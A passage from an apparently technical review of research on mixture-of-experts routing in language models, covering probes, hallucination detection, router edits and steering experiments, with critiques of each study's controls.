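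J64 is a linear function of the hidden state at a single layer. In gpt-oss-20b it covers 64 of 2,880 directions, so agreement with J64 does not imply agreement with the whole hidden state. The 64 strongest principal components of the same states identified correct solutions about as well as J64 did, but fewer of them have a recognisable meaning.

To reconstruct J64 from routing, Chen and colleagues recorded routing at three layers. They summed each expert's gate weights over a solution and divided by the number of tokens. Adding each layer's average entropy gave 99 numbers for gpt-oss-20b and 387 for models with 128 experts per layer. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, to predict the 64 axis values from these numbers, and called the predictions R64.

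The median correlation between R64 and J64 was 0.69 to 0.86 for whole solutions across eight combinations of model and settings, and 0.42 to 0.48 when using the routing of a single token. Squaring these values shows that routing accounts for roughly 48% to 75% of an axis's variance for whole solutions and 18% to 23% for single tokens. Averages over a solution are easier to predict because random errors in individual tokens cancel out.

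When the researchers shuffled the routing records among solutions, the correlation fell to about zero, so the fitting procedure did not produce the match. Both signals could still reflect just the problem or the words in the text. A stricter control first removed the part of J64 that token counts and solution length could predict. Routing then explained 8.2% of the remaining variance at low reasoning effort and 8.5% at medium effort. When the researchers swapped the records of different solutions to the same problem, these values fell to 1.5% and 1.1%.

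Routing therefore contains some solution-specific information about J64 that simple word counts do not capture. The remainder is small, which suggests that most of the overall agreement comes from wording, length and topic. A separate analysis, which sorted one layer's experts into eight groups, also suggests that wording contributes. The use of one group correlated at 0.59 with an axis that Chen and colleagues associate with reconsideration, and that group's most typical tokens included "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

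### Predicting whether a solution is correct

Chen and colleagues next tested how well the two readouts separate successful from failed solutions to the same competition problem. The baseline used how often each of 3,000 common tokens occurred in the solution. The table gives its AUROC in gpt-oss-20b and the improvement from adding either readout:

| Reasoning effort | Token counts alone | Gain from J64 | Gain from R64 |
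|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.584 | +0.135 | +0.128 |
| Medium | 0.586 | +0.129 | +0.129 |
| High | 0.730 | +0.096 | +0.093 |

R64 preserves 95% to 100% of the gain from J64, even though its correlation with the individual axes is far from perfect. The axes that help predict success may be easier to reconstruct, or routing may contain other evidence of success that compensates for the reconstruction errors.

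At high effort, much of the gain concerns whether the model finishes. About 41% of solutions reached the length limit, which the researchers counted as failures. When they scored only finished answers, neither readout had a clear benefit at high effort, although both still helped at low and medium effort.

For the larger gpt-oss-120b, J64 alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.87, well above the 0.59 to 0.72 for token counts, but adding J64 to the token counts improved the prediction by less than 0.005. Chen and colleagues explain that the 3,000 token counts dominated the combined model. A better way of combining the inputs should have used the stronger signal, so this result is weak evidence about whether J64 adds information at that scale.

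R64 looks weaker in a more practical test, where a classifier had to pick one of 64 solutions to a problem. The researchers trained it on one competition and tested it on three others. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over effort settings for the gpt-oss models:

| Model | Random pick | J64 | R64 | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
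| gpt-oss-120b | 68.4 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 78.8 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 60.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 65.6 |

In the two gpt-oss models, R64 keeps only about half of J64's advantage over a random pick. Token counts do at least as well as R64 in three of the four models, without access to the model's internals. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, J64 improves on a random pick by 4.6 points and R64 by 4.3, while the 1.8-point gain from token counts is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

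This kind of prediction does not require reconstructing J64. A classifier trained directly on the routing data was on average only 0.1 points worse than one trained on R64, so the main benefit of reconstruction is that the reconstructed values have names.

Routing was about as good as chance at predicting which final answer a solution would give, with a score of 0.493. This is compatible with recovering text from expert choices, because a text decoder uses each token's selected experts in order, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged routing over thousands of tokens.

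The main argument for R64 is convenience. The researchers' software saved routing during generation but not hidden states, so computing J64 meant running each finished solution through the model again. Apart from that second run, both measures add little computation. Generating a token with gpt-oss-20b took 38.4 milliseconds, to which recording the gate weights added 0.07 milliseconds and computing J64 added 0.09. Software that gives access to hidden states during generation would therefore remove most of R64's computational advantage.

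### Routing signals in a hallucination detector

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement in a model's answer. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) introduces InnerExpert, a detector that combines routing with other internal signals. It uses three main ideas about how a mixture-of-experts layer might behave when the model is unsure.

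Router entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its weights over the experts:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The routing weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 from the earlier example have an entropy of about 0.83. The entropy would be 0 if one expert had all the weight and 1.10 if all three had equal weight.

Expert disagreement concerns the outputs of the selected experts. InnerExpert computes their similarity as

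S = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)

where Eᵢ is the output of expert i and both sums run over the selected experts. A low value indicates disagreement. In the example, experts 3 and 1 would have a similarity of 0.83 if their outputs pointed the same way and about 0.50 if they were perpendicular. The maximum is below 1 because the unselected expert holds some of the routing weight, so the measure also depends on how the router distributes its weight.

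InnerExpert measures how concentrated expert usage has been over the answer so far. Let uᵢ be expert i's share of the routing weight that selected experts have received up to the current token. The two measures are the Gini impurity, 1 − Σᵢ uᵢ², and the effective number of experts, 1 / Σᵢ uᵢ². For three experts with shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, these are 0.625 and 2.67.

The detector also uses one score for how varied the hidden states are and another for how strongly tokens attend to themselves. A classifier combines all the signals into a score for each token, and the answer's score is the highest token score.

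Fonseca and colleagues trained InnerExpert on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025, using OLMoE and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. They tested it on 365 news questions from the first half of 2026 and on 200 questions from each of SQuAD, TruthfulQA, NQ-Open and FreshQA. Another language model, GLM-5.1, labelled the answers and marked the false passages. Its labels matched those of one human rater on 86.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

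The best version for whole answers averaged an AUROC of 0.912 on Gemma and 0.882 on OLMoE. For single tokens, the best averages were 0.753 on Gemma and 0.762 on OLMoE.

The closest competitor, HaluNet, uses hidden-state vectors and output-token probabilities. It scored 0.901 on Gemma and 0.851 on OLMoE. The small differences between HaluNet and InnerExpert depend on which classifier InnerExpert uses. Fonseca and colleagues tried five types, and only one beat HaluNet on Gemma, while three did on OLMoE. They also had to rebuild HaluNet from its published description, so the original might score differently.

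### What each signal contributes

An ablation that removed all routing signals, and another that removed the hidden-state and attention scores, would show how much each group adds. Fonseca and colleagues instead tested the signals one at a time. The table gives AUROC for whole answers:

| Signal | Source | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | Routing | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert entropy | Routing | 0.613 | 0.884 |
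| Gini impurity | Routing | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Effective number of experts | Routing | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Expert similarity | Expert outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Variety of expert outputs | Expert outputs | 0.693 | 0.722 |
| Hidden-state score | Hidden states | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Attention score | Attention | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| All signals | All | 0.882 | 0.912 |

The strongest single signal differs between Gemma and OLMoE. On Gemma, it is expert entropy, which nearly matches the full detector. The paper does not define expert entropy separately, but it is presumably the entropy of the usage shares uᵢ. On OLMoE, the hidden-state score is strongest, and all the routing signals are much weaker.

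Gemma's false answers tended to have lower router entropy than its correct ones (AUROC 0.327), although the researchers expected uncertainty to raise entropy.

Small differences in the table may mean little. The effective number of experts equals 1 / (1 − Gini impurity), so the two measures rank all answers identically for one token in one layer. Their AUROCs on OLMoE still differ by 0.086, which must come from how the researchers combined values across layers and tokens.

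For single tokens, no individual signal scored above 0.675 on OLMoE or 0.626 on Gemma. The combined detector scored about 0.75 on both models, but the tests do not show which combination of signals accounts for the improvement.

InnerExpert also reduces the hidden states to one number per layer, which makes up only 16 of its 1,360 inputs for OLMoE, while the shares of the individual experts supply 1,024. A probe trained on the full hidden state with the same labels would be a fairer test. HaluNet is the study's nearest equivalent to such a probe, and its results come close to InnerExpert's.

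A more basic problem is that a detector could score well by recognising only whether the prompt contained evidence. For each training question, the model answered once with supporting evidence in the prompt and once without. Gemma hallucinated in 13.3% of answers with evidence and 85.4% of those without, so such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on these data. For OLMoE, it would be about 0.80. The dataset statistics also list equal numbers of answers with and without evidence for all five test sets, although the main text says that only two of them have evidence.

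Answer length could reveal whether the model had evidence. In the published examples, Gemma often answers with a few words such as "Queen Mary 2" when it has evidence and writes full sentences when it does not. Each token uses eight experts per layer, so a one-token answer uses at most eight per layer, while a longer answer usually uses more. Usage concentration may therefore partly measure length. The study has no baseline for answer length and no separate scores for answers with and without evidence, so it does not show how well routing detects a false statement among otherwise similar answers.

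InnerExpert is also a slow substitute for hidden states. It made generation take about three times as long on OLMoE and two and a half times as long on Gemma, mostly because of the time needed to compute its signals. HaluNet added 8% to 10% to generation time.

### Router confidence on scrambled text

Router uncertainty behaves more as expected when the input itself is abnormal. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the token order of 16 web texts. Router confidence, measured as each token's highest routing weight averaged over the text, was lower for the scrambled texts than for the originals.

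They attribute this to training on ordinary text, which aligns the router's rows with directions in which normal hidden states vary. The hidden states of scrambled text have smaller components along those directions, so the logits are closer together. Halving the logits 2, 1 and 3 from the earlier example would lower the highest routing weight from 0.67 to 0.51. The researchers confirmed the weaker alignment for reversed text.

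The test shows that routers react to very unusual input, but it does not compare them with hidden states or with the model's next-token probabilities, which should also respond to nonsensical text. A false answer is usually fluent, so low confidence on scrambled text does not imply low confidence on falsehoods. The reversed result for router entropy on Gemma is a reason to treat scrambled text and falsehoods separately.

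### Moral content in expert outputs

Routing can also contain information that a probe would find even when the average effect on routing is weak. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested where OLMoE represents the difference between moral and neutral sentences, using 240 matched pairs. In one pair, the moral sentence is about offering shelter to someone in a storm, and the neutral one is about offering directions to someone lost in a city.

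Probes on OLMoE's full hidden state distinguished the sentences with up to 99.0% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson then ran all 64 experts of every layer on each sentence, including those the router would not have selected, and trained a separate probe on each expert's output. Of these 1,024 probes, 1,020 were more than 75% accurate. The probes in layer 14 had an average accuracy of 93.0%.

The study has no equivalent probe on router logits and only compares each expert's average routing weight for moral and neutral sentences. The largest difference was 1.8 percentage points, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that routing does not depend on moral content. But with 64 experts the average routing weight is 1.6%, so a difference of 1.8 points is not obviously small.

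Even tiny differences in individual router logits could add up. If each logit differed between moral and neutral sentences by 0.3 standard deviations, a classifier using one logit would be right about 56% of the time. With 64 independent logits, the combined difference would be 0.3 × √64 = 2.4 standard deviations, and accuracy would rise to about 88%. Real logits are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but only a probe on all of them could show whether the router's scores reflect moral content.

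The title refers to a separate result about noise. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states of OLMoE and of OLMo-2 1B, a similar model without experts, until probe accuracy fell below 60%. OLMo-2 tolerated about four times as much noise, although both models had the same peak accuracy without it. The proposed reason is that averaging over experts dilutes their output, which varied 74 times less than the output of OLMo-2's feed-forward layers. But averaging eight independent outputs of equal size would reduce their variation only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so most of the gap must have another cause.

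Noise in the router's logits harmed the probe's performance much less than noise in the expert outputs. The probe read the experts' combined output in both cases, and almost any expert's output is enough to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. The probe can therefore succeed even when strong noise in the logits makes the choice of experts nearly random, so the result does not show that the logits represent moral content more robustly.

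## Whether expert choices affect behaviour or only reflect it

A routing record shows which experts ran, but not whether those experts control the properties that a probe can predict from their selection. Researchers test this by changing which experts run or how much weight they get. These edits can have large effects, but often not the ones that the experts' labels suggest.

### When a different route makes no difference

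Two different routes can produce the same output. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for routes that differ in a single expert. If the two experts produce the same output for the token and have the same gate weight, and everything else is equal, the next-token probabilities are identical. In the earlier example, experts 3 and 1 run with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing expert 1 with an expert that has the same weight and gives the same output would change the routing record but not the text.

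Jin and colleagues argue that different routes can produce the same output, so the route cannot be inferred from the output alone, and a change of route need not change behaviour. The route still matters in reinforcement learning, which is their interest, because only the experts that run receive direct updates. Their argument does not show that different routes commonly produce the same output. How often they do depends on how much the experts' outputs differ.

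### A separate dictionary for each expert

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) measured how much it helps to know which expert produced an output. They studied one layer of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, where each token is sent to 8 of 128 experts. They gave each expert its own small sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 512 features. Each token could draw only on the dictionaries of its eight selected experts, using up to four features from each.

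They compared this design with three controls that could also use up to 32 features per token. Two of the controls assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank in the router's ordering, from 1 to 8, and ignored which expert it was. The third kept 128 dictionaries but reassigned them to experts at random for every text. The scores are the share of variance explained in the experts' weighted outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

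| Dictionaries | Features available per token | Reconstructing the output | Predicting the output from the expert's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features for each expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| 8,192 features for each rank | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| 512 features for each rank | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| 512 features, randomly reassigned | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The control with 8,192 features per rank explains less than the per-expert design, even though it has as many parameters and 16 times as many features to choose from. The control with 512 features per rank has the same number of features to choose from as the per-expert design. Random reassignment keeps the architecture and removes only the lasting link between an expert and its dictionary. Its score is especially low partly because each of its 128 dictionaries receives one sixteenth as many outputs as each of the eight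 rank dictionaries, but still has to cover every expert.

Some of the advantage follows from the architecture. The last step of each expert multiplies 704 numbers by a matrix, so the expert's outputs can vary along at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 directions. Knowing the expert therefore narrows the possible outputs even before the dictionary is trained. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the margin this explains.

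The same limit makes two experts unlikely to produce exactly equal outputs, because the spans of two unrelated sets of 704 directions in a 2,816-dimensional space share only the zero vector. However, two experts' outputs can differ without changing the model's output if later layers are insensitive to the difference.

The study covers one layer of one model, with ten million training tokens. The researchers also used the evaluation text while developing the method. They did not test whether the features are meaningful or whether the model still works when the reconstructions replace the real outputs. The result is evidence that experts write different things, but not that these differences affect behaviour.

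### How routers and experts come to match

Training gives a router row and its expert a shared history. The expert begins as the router does, by computing dot products with the hidden state h. Let rᵢ be the router row of expert i and w a row of the expert's own input matrices. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the gradients of the training loss L therefore have the same form:

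∂L/∂rᵢ = γh and ∂L/∂w = δh

Here γ and δ are single numbers, so both gradients lie along h. If the expert does not run for a token, the language-modelling loss changes neither the router row nor the expert's input weights. Over training, both therefore accumulate the hidden states of the tokens the expert processed. This makes them likely to align, but alignment isn't guaranteed because the common optimiser AdamW rescales each coordinate separately.

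In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, selected experts with higher router scores tended to respond more strongly in this first step. Selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones through both input matrices in OLMoE, but clearly through only one of the two in each of the other models.

Ahrac and colleagues then tested whether OLMoE's experts depend on the direction the router uses to select them. They kept the selected experts and their gate weights fixed, and removed the component along the router row from each selected expert's input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions taken from the expert's own weights. Of the 33 directions, removing the router's raised the loss the most in only one layer, but it was among the five most harmful to remove in 14. An expert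 therefore depends on the direction that leads to its selection, although the test doesn't show which properties of the text that direction represents.

Load balancing may weaken this match, because a balancing loss updates every router row on every token. In two models with one billion parameters each, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model trained with a balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 in the model that used adjustable biases instead. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss breaks the match. But a component that all rows share only adds the same offset to every logit, so similar rows can still separate tokens well. The two models also had almost the same training perplexity, 15.09 and 15.01.

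### Suppressing the experts linked to planning

The largest practical effect comes from *Routes of Reasoning*. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after finding it, and Wang and colleagues tried to stop this by editing router scores. They identified the experts that run more often during one kind of reasoning step and set those experts' scores below the lowest score in the layer. The model then selected experts and computed gate weights as usual.

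Such an edit removes an expert and also changes what the other experts contribute. In the worked example, suppressing expert 3 brings in expert 2 with a gate weight of 0.27 and raises the weight of expert 1 from 0.27 to 0.73. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) instead deletes one expert's contribution without selecting a replacement or rescaling the others, so expert 1 would keep its weight of 0.27. This isolates what one expert adds, while rerouting shows how the model behaves when that expert is unavailable.

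Wang and colleagues tested four models on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and cryptography. Their edits reduced the number of generated tokens in all 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy fell in only two combinations, by at most 0.5 percentage points. Equally large edits to random experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 combinations and often lowered accuracy. A prompt asking for concise reasoning shortened the output less than their edits did in every combination.

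The random edits show that disturbing the router does not by itself shorten reasoning, but they do not show that the chosen experts were effective because of their link to planning. The researchers had picked the kind of step and the number of experts that worked best on separate development problems, whereas the random sets matched the chosen experts only in number. Choosing the best of many random sets on the same development problems would be a stricter control.

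All the edits chosen in this way suppressed planning experts. On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing the experts for other kinds of step did not help:

| Suppressed experts | Change in generated tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning | −22% |
| Reflection | +5% |
| Restatement | +1% |
| Execution | +52% |

In one problem that Wang and colleagues present in detail, suppressing the reflection experts lowered the number of sentences expressing doubt from seven to three. The model still checked its answer four times, although it should have checked less if those experts controlled checking. Suppressing the planning experts also left three expressions of doubt, and it halved the number of checks. This is a single example, but the averages also show that the experts' labels are a poor guide to their effects.

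Qwen3.6 still planned when its planning experts were suppressed. The researchers rewound the model to 314 points after its first answer and let it continue with and without suppression. With normal routing, it next planned to finish in 23 cases and to try a new approach in another 23. With the experts suppressed, it planned to finish in 68 cases and to try a new approach in 11. Suppression made little difference before the first answer, which the model reached after 422 tokens with suppression and 441 without.

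Wang and colleagues explain that every round of checking starts with a plan, so redirecting the plan removes the whole round. But "planning" may be the wrong label. Between 82% and 88% of the models' planning sentences came after the first answer, so the experts may be linked to starting another check, or merely to opening words such as "Alternatively". Blocking those words without changing the router would help distinguish these explanations.

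### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

Researchers can also make the router favour certain experts and see whether the expected behaviour appears. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B. For a concept or a particular use of a token, they found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer and added 8 to its router logit during generation.

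One experiment forced the colon that precedes a type in program code onto the expert path of a colon in clock times. The share of digits in the following text rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. The model wrote strings such as "188108824081" rather than valid times, so the path made digits more likely but was not enough to make the model write times.

Paths for concepts had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, so the model was not simply repeating the words used to build the path. The total probability of those English words was still below 1%. A path for money also made money words more likely, but the model did not write about money any more than with a random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the text because each digit makes another more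 likely. Consistent with this, promoting the clock-time path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

Adding 8 to a logit also raised the promoted expert's gate weight to about 0.96, whereas a top expert normally has about 0.42. The researchers therefore forced the religion experts into the selection at lower weights. At 0.42, religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unedited model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not make religious words more likely at any weight. The choice of expert therefore determines the direction of the effect, but a list of selected experts does not show whether an expert had enough weight to matter.

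An expert that can promote a concept may not be necessary for it. Athmaram and colleagues found that removing one expert that the model had selected on its own did not reliably lower the probability of the concept's words more than removing a comparable expert did. The remaining experts may have compensated.

Side effects also appeared, as one would expect from experts with many roles. The path for nature made religious words more likely and words about nature less likely. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had a strong effect, and law had a weak one. The religion effect also varied between models, from 3.2 times that of a random path in Qwen1.5-MoE to 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

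### Experts that write in one direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak had much more precise control over single experts in the small model they built for *Geometric Routing*, the one from the earlier test of the word "bank". They steered it by moving the vector that the router compares with the experts towards the vector of a chosen expert. Steering towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after" made time words more likely for 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%.

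Blocking some experts also changed the model's predictions. Blocking the time expert reduced the probability of time words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking an expert for place names reduced the probability of geographic words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers or for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because those experts rarely ran on the test prompts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak report that blocking a random expert changed nothing. But each layer has 1,024 experts and runs at most 12 of them for a token, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* uses a stricter control, comparing the chosen expert with others that ran in the same layer on the same prompt.

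The model's design also makes these results likely. Each expert writes along a single direction, so it always affects the same words, with varying strength. Its label comes from that direction, so it is unsurprising that running the expert more often promotes those words. Rewriting the direction of the geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% without affecting unrelated prompts.

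An expert in an ordinary model can write along hundreds of directions, depending on the token. The small model also learned only from Wikipedia text, and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that their findings extend to large models. Steering probably does not depend on the cosine router, because a version with a linear router could also be steered. The small model's single-direction experts are a more important difference from ordinary models, and the uneven results from Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that ordinary experts are harder to control.

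### Swapping router logits and hidden states

None of these experiments shows whether information that a probe can read from the router affects the output through the choice of experts. *RouteVerify* tests this for the correctness of a reasoning step, which probes can detect in router logits. Du and colleagues asked nine models to judge a step as correct or incorrect. While a model read one solution, they replaced its router logits with logits recorded on another solution, without changing the text.

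Each pair consisted of two solutions to the same problem, one with an error at the step in question. Swapping the router logits at every layer between the two solutions shifted judgements towards the other solution's label in all nine models. The shift was larger than for random changes of the same size, and the swap reversed 6% to 23% of verdicts.

An edit could move each judgement towards the other solution's label without transferring any information about correctness. Suppose a model's preference for "incorrect" is −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the erroneous one. An edit that merely confuses the model might move both preferences to 0, which would bring each judgement closer to the other solution's label.

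Du and colleagues therefore kept one solution fixed and inserted logits from a correct and an erroneous step of a different problem. If the logits carry correctness into the judgement, the erroneous step should make "incorrect" more likely. They did the same with the combined expert outputs and with the hidden state after the layer. The table gives the average difference when they replaced the values for the last token at one layer:

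| Model | Hidden state | Expert outputs | Router logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.71 | 0.119 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.66 | 0.052 | −0.007 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Replacing router logits in one layer made no reliable difference in any of the nine models. Replacing them in all layers and throughout the step made a reliable difference only in gpt-oss-20b, and the effect was small (0.07). Replacing hidden states had the expected effect in eight models, whether or not the fixed solution was correct, and replacing expert outputs did in five.

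The comparison with hidden states is uneven because replacing a hidden state also replaces everything that attention and earlier layers have contributed, possibly including a judgement the model has already formed. Expert outputs are a closer match because the router logits act on the model through them. The effect of the expert outputs suggests that information about correctness lies more in what the experts compute than in which experts run. Data from six models also show that the difference between correct and erroneous logits is at most 15% of the total shift from swapping logits, so most of that shift is unrelated to correctness.

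### Changing behaviour without changing the route

The usual way to steer a model is to add a direction to its hidden states, for example the average difference between states for truthful and untruthful answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, this can also change which experts run. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding only the router-blind part of the direction, which leaves the router logits at that layer unchanged.

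The change can still reach later routers through the residual stream, and the method restores the original logits at selected later layers as well.

Averaged over six models, the share of TruthfulQA questions for which the model preferred the truthful answer rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. In a fact-editing test, the model preferred a new, false statement to the original fact in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. Both behaviours can therefore change a great deal while the edited layers still select the same experts.

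Steering hidden states has side effects too. After the factual edits, the models preferred the right answer for 22.9% of neighbouring facts, down from 85.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperforms RepE, an established steering method that does not protect the routing. But RepE also builds its directions differently, so the comparison does not show how much protecting the routing helps.

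Other parts of the model can also influence the output without appearing in a routing record. Shared experts are one example, and *Routes of Reasoning* did not edit them. Attention is another, because it has no router. If attention copies a name from an earlier sentence into the answer, the routing record does not show the copying, although the result may affect later expert choices.
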